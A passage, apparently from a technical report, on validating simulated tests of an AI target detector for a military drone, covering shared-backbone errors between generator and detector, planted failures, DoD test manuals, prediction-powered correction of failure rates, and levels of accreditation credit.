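A conventional renderer draws scenes from hand-written rules for light, shape and surface, so it has no pretrained weights to share with the detector. However, someone has to build each scene. According to Ma and colleagues, conventional simulators also struggle with visually complex scenes and with objects that change shape. A net draped over a tank presents both problems. The renderer also omits whatever its programmers did not model, such as the reflections missing from Dolgov's spacecraft images. If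 the supplier trained the detector on images from the same renderer, the two still share an origin.

Some simulators combine the two approaches. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates camera images inside a driving simulator that handles traffic and physics separately. This protects the test from a world model's mistakes about motion, but a net could still be missing from the drone test because the images would still come from a learned generator.

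Another option is a learned generator trained on different data, though it may need extensive preparation. PrimeSim used 30,110 hours of robot recordings to turn Wan2.2 into a simulator that follows actions. Adapting that simulator to an unfamiliar robot then took 100 to 200 training steps, whereas Wan2.2 without that preparation still did not follow actions after 2,000. If only the related generator has been prepared this way, the team may have to repeat the work for the new one. Switching to another company's generator does not guarantee independence, since models from different companies often make the same errors.

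Real recordings remove the generator from the test. Photographs of tanks under real nets, for example, test whether the detector can find the tanks without relying on a generator to render the nets correctly. Recordings suit a detector better than a control policy, because the recorded view does not change when the policy steers. They also cover only what someone has filmed, and the system may have trained on them. When Gao and colleagues tested video prediction on 1,024 recorded episodes, one of the released models they compared had trained on 1,015 of them.

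### Planting known failures

The team can use known failures to identify which generator is wrong, which the crossing does not show. They pick conditions in which detector 1 has failed in repeated live flights, recreate them in both generators, and count how many failures each one reproduces. Suppose detector 1 reliably misses the tank in 20 such conditions, and the related generator reproduces 6 of those misses while the separate one reproduces 15. The related generator then hides more of the known failures, which points to the top row of the earlier table rather than the middle one.

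Each planted failure needs a control, a similar condition in which the detector passes in live testing. Without controls, a generator whose pictures were too poor for any detector to work would reproduce all 20 failures and look perfect. Zhang and colleagues similarly compared pairs of nearby conditions, checking whether a world model gave the lower success rate to the condition in which the policy did worse in the reference simulator.

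| Change between the two conditions | Best world model, right direction | Reference simulator run again |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the object | 68.5% | 100% |
| Orientation of the object | 59.0% | 95% |
| Size of the object | 75.8% | 100% |

No world model did best on all three. Ctrl-World had the highest score for size but only 35.9 per cent for orientation, while GE-Sim had the highest for orientation and 42.4 per cent for size. For the drone team, this suggests that reproducing the detector's misses at long range would be little evidence about nets. The planted failures have to include the kind of condition that worries the team.

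In one encouraging case, RoboWorld's simulator reproduced a policy's tendency to pick the wrong object, which testers had seen on real robots. This is a single case that the developers chose to show, so we can't infer from it how many other known failures the simulator would miss.

Planted failures require live flights at first, but the team can reuse them to test every new version of the generator. They become less informative once developers tune the generator to reproduce them, because a generator fitted to the 20 conditions may still miss failures in a twenty-first. They also test only for known weaknesses, whereas the team is mainly concerned with failures nobody has seen.

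### A better generator or a separate one

A more independent generator is often a worse one, and the false-pass formula can be used to estimate roughly how much quality is worth giving up for independence. In the earlier example, the system fails live in 5 per cent of conditions. A related generator with masking defects in 2 per cent of conditions and r = 0.5 hid failures in about 1.6 per cent, roughly a third of the live failures.

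A separate generator with r = 0 hides a share of live failures equal to its defect rate. It therefore hides fewer failures than the related generator unless it has masking defects in more than about 33 per cent of conditions, which is about sixteen times the related generator's defect rate.

This advantage shrinks quickly if the separate generator is not fully independent. For example, both generators may have trouble with nets because photographs of nets are rare.

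| r for the separate generator | Defect rate at which it hides as many failures as the related one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2% |

At r = 0.2, a separate generator with defects in 10 per cent of conditions is already the worse choice. The team can't determine r from the lineage list, so it needs at least some matched trials or planted failures to base a decision on this table.

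The team can also use both generators and count a condition as passed only if the detector passes in each. Suppose the related generator hides a third of live failures and the separate one, which has defects in 20 per cent of conditions, hides a fifth. If they hide failures independently, only about 7 per cent of live failures will be hidden by both. The overlap will be larger if rare photographs cause trouble for both generators.

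All these figures treat every condition as equally important. A defect rate of 2 per cent would not be reassuring if the defects were all in scenes with netted tanks and the mission was to find netted tanks. The defect rate also doesn't measure how realistic the pictures look. Ma and colleagues found that how well a world model worked as a test depended mainly on whether it kept following the policy's actions over a long run, and much less on realism over a few frames.

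The formula's largest omission is spurious failures. It covers defects that hide a weakness, but a crude generator will also draw things that make a sound system fail. Suppose the separate generator has masking defects in 20 per cent of conditions, and also causes a failure in 10 per cent of the conditions that the system would pass live. In 1,000 simulated runs it produces about 135 failures, of which 40 are real. The related generator, if it causes no spurious failures, produces 34, all real. The team would have to investigate 101 more failed runs to find six more real failures. It might also get used to blaming the generator and dismiss a real failure.

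Any comparison of success rates, including the crossing, can miss hidden failures when spurious failures offset them. *DreamTrue* ran four policies on 60 cases each in Ctrl-World. In 26 runs the world model showed a success where the reference simulator had shown a failure, and the published figures imply the reverse in 13 runs. The world model was therefore wrong in 39 of 240 runs, but its average success rate was only 5.4 points too high. Similarly, if the related generator hid failures of detector 1 in 8 per cent of scenes and caused spurious ones in another 8 per cent, detector 1's score would not change and the interaction would be zero.

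## Deciding how much weight a simulated result can bear

The drone team now has a lineage list and a table of 60 matched trials, and may also have swapped generators. Someone must use this evidence to decide how much weight a simulated pass can be given. In US defense programs, two manuals govern that decision for operational tests, which check whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions.

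### The manuals of December 2024

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers any simulation whose results stand in for required live data. Its companion, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers tests of systems that contain AI. Both appear to still be in force. The official list of manuals, now published under the department's new name as the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no change to either as of July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no change to the manuals' parent instruction as of June.

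The two manuals may soon be revised. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, recommends in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that military testers make more use of digital twins, which are detailed simulated copies of a system. The department agreed, and as of March 2026 it planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year. GAO does not name the two manuals, so they may not change, but a tester should check for new editions before relying on them.

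Under the simulation manual, the agency that runs the operational test also accredits the simulation. It sets the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. It can accredit the simulation only for the operating conditions in which validation is complete. If the drone team has validated its generator only on uncovered vehicles, the agency cannot accredit it for netted ones.

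The manual prohibits validating a simulation with data "used to create, fit, or train it". This rules out validating the drone's generator with the 20 photographs of netted vehicles. On a strict reading, it also rules out the web photographs used to train backbone A, which the team may be unable to list. The manual also calls for using live results to improve the simulation, so the team has to reserve some flights for validation only.

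The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from random effects and shrinks with more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from "unknown but constant errors" and does not depend on the number of samples. A generator that leaves out nets makes a systematic error, so thousands of extra simulated trials only narrow the interval around the wrong failure rate.

This error varies, however. It is close to zero for uncovered vehicles and large for netted ones, and it differs between detectors. A single figure for systematic uncertainty would average the netted scenes with all the others and make the error look small.

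Validation reports must estimate both kinds of uncertainty, even where no live data exist. The manual suggests Monte Carlo simulation as one method, which runs many randomly varied cases, but if they all go through the same generator, none will contain a proper net. The manual also allows rough estimates from educated guesses, which could work better here if whoever makes them has read the lineage list.

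For conditions without live data, the manual suggests expert review, sensitivity analysis or comparison with a more detailed simulation. It also allows testers to extrapolate from other conditions using physical laws, but warns that missing live data may prevent accreditation. Physical laws can predict how a radar echo weakens with distance, but no comparable law predicts how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar net. According to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the methods in a separate guidebook on modeling and simulation cannot validate a simulation in regions with no live data where the system's behavior may be highly nonlinear.

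### Different pictures from one generator

The AI manual distinguishes four kinds of data: data for training a model, data for tuning it, an ordinary test set that developers share with testers, and an independent test set that testers keep from developers. The independent test set must have "no common instance" with the other three, and it may contain real data, synthetic data or both.

Suppose the supplier trained its detector partly on 5,000 generated pictures, and the test agency makes 5,000 new ones with the same generator and different random seeds. No picture is in both sets, so the test set satisfies the rule. But if the generator leaves out nets, the detector learns nothing about them from the generated pictures, and the test doesn't check for them. The same can happen if the supplier trained only on photographs but built the detector on the generator's backbone.

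The rule does protect against a model scoring well because it has memorized the test items, since memorization concerns individual pictures. But common-mode errors come from the process that made the pictures, so new pictures from the same process contain them too.

Other parts of the manual narrow the gap. Program managers must give testers access to training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers should also seek contract terms that give them the model's architecture and trained weights. Test plans must describe how the origins of the training and test data differ, and state which data are synthetic. With these rights, a tester could fill in much of the lineage list for the system under test. But neither manual requires anyone to compare the system's lineage with the simulator's.

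Two methods that the AI manual mentions could even give false confidence. One measures how much the test set differs from the training set. Generated desert scenes differ greatly from generated forest scenes, but the nets can be missing from both. The other, differential testing, works like back-to-back testing of redundant programs and also misses errors that the compared systems share.

The AI manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A drone policy trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model is therefore outside its scope, although such a policy is especially likely to exploit its simulator's errors. A learned scene generator used as a test tool falls under the simulation manual, which covers any digital representation of a system or its environment. That manual requires validation but has no procedure specific to learned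 generators.

To close the gap, a rule would have to cover more than shared instances. It would have to require live evidence whenever the test data and the system share a generator, labeler, teacher or set of weights.

### The guidebooks of 2025

Two guidebooks give non-binding advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system. The AI guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to later releases. It also notes that no official guidance yet existed on validating and accrediting the data used to build machine-learning models.

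The guidebook recognizes that synthetic data are particularly hard to accredit. Testers may need to understand how a generator made the data and to accredit the generator separately for that use. It expects testers to insist on accrediting the independent test data themselves.

The guidebook's account of common practice shows that test data can be far from independent of the training data. Developers often set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, and may pass part of that to outside testers. The guidebook advises checking that the portions are statistically similar. If the drone team set aside 4 of its 20 photographs of nets, those 4 would show the same kind of net at the same range as the rest, with outlines drawn by the same labeler. The detector might do well on them without being able to handle any other kind of net.

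Two of the guidebook's checks could reveal a missing net. The first runs principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a set of data varies, separately on the real and synthetic data. Very different results suggest a flaw in the generator. The second compares which features most influence the model on real and on synthetic inputs. For example, the detector might depend on a tank's outline in the generated pictures and on something else in photographs. Both checks require real photographs of netted vehicles.

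The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends "independent, government-owned" simulation to separate the test from the developer's goals. This makes it harder for a supplier to tune the test in its own favor, but the government's generator and the supplier's detector could still share errors if both started from the same public backbone.

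The September guidebook describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and warns against relying on it too much. It also suggests using simulation to decide where live testing is worth the cost, with more tests for systems that perform poorly or whose performance is uncertain. In the drone test, the system passes nearly every simulated run with netted tanks. Its performance on them would therefore look strong and fairly certain, and the team would use its live flights to test other cases.

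### Correcting the simulated failure rate

Matched trials can correct a simulated failure rate as well as cast doubt on it. Prediction-powered inference makes the correction by combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trustworthy results. Astronomers, for example, can have a network classify many galaxies and people check some of them. Badithela and colleagues apply the method to robots, using simulated runs as the predictions.

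Let f be 1 if the system fails in a simulated trial and 0 if it passes, and let Y be the same for a live trial. With N simulated trials and n matched ones, the estimate is

corrected failure rate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the simulated failure rate. The second is the average amount by which the simulator was wrong in the matched trials.

Suppose the drone team runs 10,000 simulated trials and the detector fails in 10 per cent of them. In the 60 matched trials it failed 12 times live and 6 times in simulation, so the correction is (12 − 6)/60, or 10 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected failure rate of 20 per cent.

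The simulator's average error cancels regardless of its cause, so the team does not need to know r or whether the backbone caused the error. A common-mode error makes the correction larger but doesn't bias the result.

But it can make the result less precise. Y − f was 1 in the 9 trials with hidden failures, −1 in the 3 with spurious failures and 0 in the other 48. Its variance is 0.19, which gives a standard error of √(0.19/60), or about 5.6 percentage points. The live results alone have a variance of 0.16 and a standard error of about 5.2 points, so adding 10,000 simulated trials made the estimate slightly less precise than using the 60 flights alone.

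With many simulated trials, the method improves on live trials only if

Var(f) < 2·Cov(Y, f)

The simulator has to fail the system in the right trials often enough to make up for the noise it adds. In the drone's table, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.06.

The team can limit the damage by multiplying f by a weight λ wherever it appears in the formula. The best value is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which here is 0.03/0.09, or one third. This equals the detector's live failure rate in the trials it failed in simulation (3 of 6, or 50 per cent) minus its live failure rate in the trials it passed in simulation (9 of 54, or 17 per cent). If the best λ is zero, the detector fails live equally often whether it passed or failed in simulation, and the simulated trials drop out of the estimate.

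With λ at one third, the standard error falls to about 5.0 points, the same as 64 live flights would give without a simulator. For estimating the overall failure rate, an unlimited number of simulated trials therefore adds only as much precision as about four more live flights. Even this figure is optimistic, because the team has to estimate λ from the same 60 trials.

### When the correction saves flights

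*Sim2Val* (2025) reports much better results with the weighted version, which statisticians call a control variate, in estimating how an automated car performs on the road. For one measure, how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples alone.

The simulator in that study rebuilt scenes from the car's own recordings, and its results correlated with the real ones at above 0.9. With unlimited simulated runs, the variance falls by about the square of the correlation, which is at least 81 per cent for the car but only 6 per cent in the drone's table, where the correlation is 0.25. The driving measures were also continuous distances, which give more information per trial than a pass or a fail.

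Badithela and colleagues used a conventional physics simulator to cut the number of trials on real robots by 20 to 25 per cent. In one of their cases, the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulator to help. They also offer a version of their method that loses less precision when the simulator is poor, by dividing the permitted error between the combined interval and one from real trials alone.

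Even a simulator that misses most failures can reduce the number of flights needed if it causes no spurious failures. In the earlier example with r = 0.5, the system failed in 5 per cent of conditions, and the simulator missed about 3.8 of those 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate would need about 23 per cent fewer flights than live testing alone.

The danger in that example is the small sample. In 60 random flights, the team has about a one in ten chance of seeing no hidden failures. The correction and its calculated standard error would then both be zero, and the team would report a failure rate of 1.2 per cent with great confidence. But 60 trials without a hidden failure are compatible with a hidden-failure rate of up to about 4.9 per cent. Badithela and colleagues avoid this problem by using intervals that remain valid for small samples.

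Their guarantee also requires the live trials to be a random draw from the simulated conditions. Suppose the drone team flew half its 60 trials over netted vehicles, which appear in one in twenty scenes on real missions, and the simulator's shortfall of six failures came entirely from those 30 flights. The correction is 20 points for netted scenes and zero for the rest. Weighting these by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a correction of 1 point for an ordinary mission instead of 10. A team that flies targeted trials must reweight them this way or leave them out of the correction.

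*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends real-world checks of cases where a simulated result is uncertain. These checks help find faults, but they too are a targeted sample, and an error shared by the simulator and the tested system may not look uncertain. The survey also recommends validating failure types as well as scores and rankings, and recalibrating whenever the evaluator changes. For the drone, a new judge or a new version of the generator would invalidate the old correction.

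### Four levels of credit

The accreditation authority can now choose how much a simulated pass counts for.

| Credit | Use of simulated results | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A simulated pass counts as a live pass in every mission condition | Almost no hidden failures in a large random sample of matched trials |
| Checked conditions only | A simulated pass counts where matched trials support it | Enough matched trials in each group of conditions |
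| Finding faults only | Failures guide live trials, and passes count for nothing | Simulated failures that often recur live |
| None | Only live results count | None |

Giving simulated results full credit appeals most to a team that needs thousands of cases or cannot safely fly the hardest ones. The best evidence for doing so is close agreement between average scores. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a misranking measure (MMRV) of only 0.002 alongside the correlation of 0.983. But the world model in that study received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and the policy did not choose new actions from the generated frames. If the actions came from the real sessions, the policy had already responded to the real scene, so the simulator could not have hidden a weakness in the policy's perception. The drone's detector receives only generated images, so the simulator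 could hide such a weakness in the detector.

Full credit also requires many matched trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that hidden failures occur in fewer than 1 per cent of conditions, the team needs about 300 random matched trials without one. If the system also never fails in those flights, the team has shown directly, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, and no longer needs the simulator for that claim.

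The simulator saves work when the team reuses it to test later versions of the detector without repeating the flights. Reuse is sound only if the simulator hides the new version's weaknesses no better than it hid the old one's, and a change of backbone can make that untrue. Google DeepMind's developers had much more evidence for judging this than a drone team would. According to *Physical AI*, they compared their Veo simulator with more than 1,600 real-world evaluations of eight versions of their robot policy.

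Giving credit only in checked conditions comes closest to the simulation manual's rule that validation must cover the relevant region of operating conditions. It lets the team use the simulator for ordinary scenes and real flights for nets. But the conditions are hard to divide up. If the team splits its 60 trials evenly among six groups, each group has 10, and even 10 trials without a hidden failure are compatible with a hidden-failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Broader groups give tighter limits, but a broad group such as "daylight, short range" may include a kind of net that nobody thought to fly over.

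A team needs to trust the simulator least when it uses it only to find faults. In the drone's table, half the trials that failed in simulation also failed live, while a fifth of all 60 trials failed live. Flights in conditions where the simulation fails would therefore find faults two and a half times as often as flights chosen without it. A common-mode error then makes the team miss some faults, but it cannot produce a false pass, because the team doesn't count simulated passes.

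Choosing flights from simulated failures can still mislead the team. Nine of the 12 live failures occurred in conditions that the detector passed in simulation, so a team that flew only where the detector had failed in simulation would have missed them. The team should reserve some flights for randomly chosen conditions and some for the shared rows of the lineage list.

Giving simulated results no credit makes sense when most of the lineage list is "unknown" and the team has no matched trials, or when the team can fly enough to answer the question directly. It also saves the cost of a simulator, which the September guidebook lists as a drawback of simulation. But conditions that are impossible to fly then remain untested. Teams face the most pressure to give credit in these cases, where they have the least evidence to justify it. The simulation manual gives simulated threats and targets as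 an example of proper use when testers cannot obtain real ones, but without real ones the team has no matched trials.

The manual's partial solution is to validate a simulation in parts. For instance, the team might have photographs of an enemy vehicle that it can't fly over. It could check the generator's pictures of that vehicle without a flight by running the detector on the photographs and on generated copies of them. Simulated results for the untested parts, such as the drone's approach, would still not count as evidence.

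For vehicles under nets, the drone team should use its simulator only to find faults, based on the evidence in its table. The simulator missed 9 of 12 failures and shares a backbone with the detector, and its results barely improved the estimate. For uncovered vehicles, the team could apply for credit for simulated results after flying enough random matched trials.

### What the accreditation report should record

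The simulation manual requires a report to give the simulation's uncertainty, assumptions, capabilities and limitations, and the live data used to validate it. The report must also explain what the uncertainty means for the intended use, and by what criteria the authority accredited the simulation. A team that suspects common-mode errors should add:

- the exact versions of the simulator, the judge and the system under test, with hashes of their weight files
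- the lineage list, including every "unknown", and the simulators in which the supplier trained or selected the system
- how the team chose the live conditions, and whether any of the flights had already gone into training or tuning
- the two-by-two table for each group of conditions, with the hidden share and its interval
- the corrected failure rate next to the rate from live trials alone, so that a reader can see how much precision the simulator added
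- how often the judge agreed with people who labeled the live trials
- the level of credit for each group of conditions, and the mission conditions in which nobody flew
- the changes that end the accreditation, such as a new backbone, labeler, teacher, judge or generator setting

The manual also requires protection for any report that reveals a weakness an adversary could exploit. An enemy could learn from a table of hidden failures which nets to use, so the team will probably have to restrict access to the table. Commanders who receive only a summary still need to know the level of credit and the conditions it covers.
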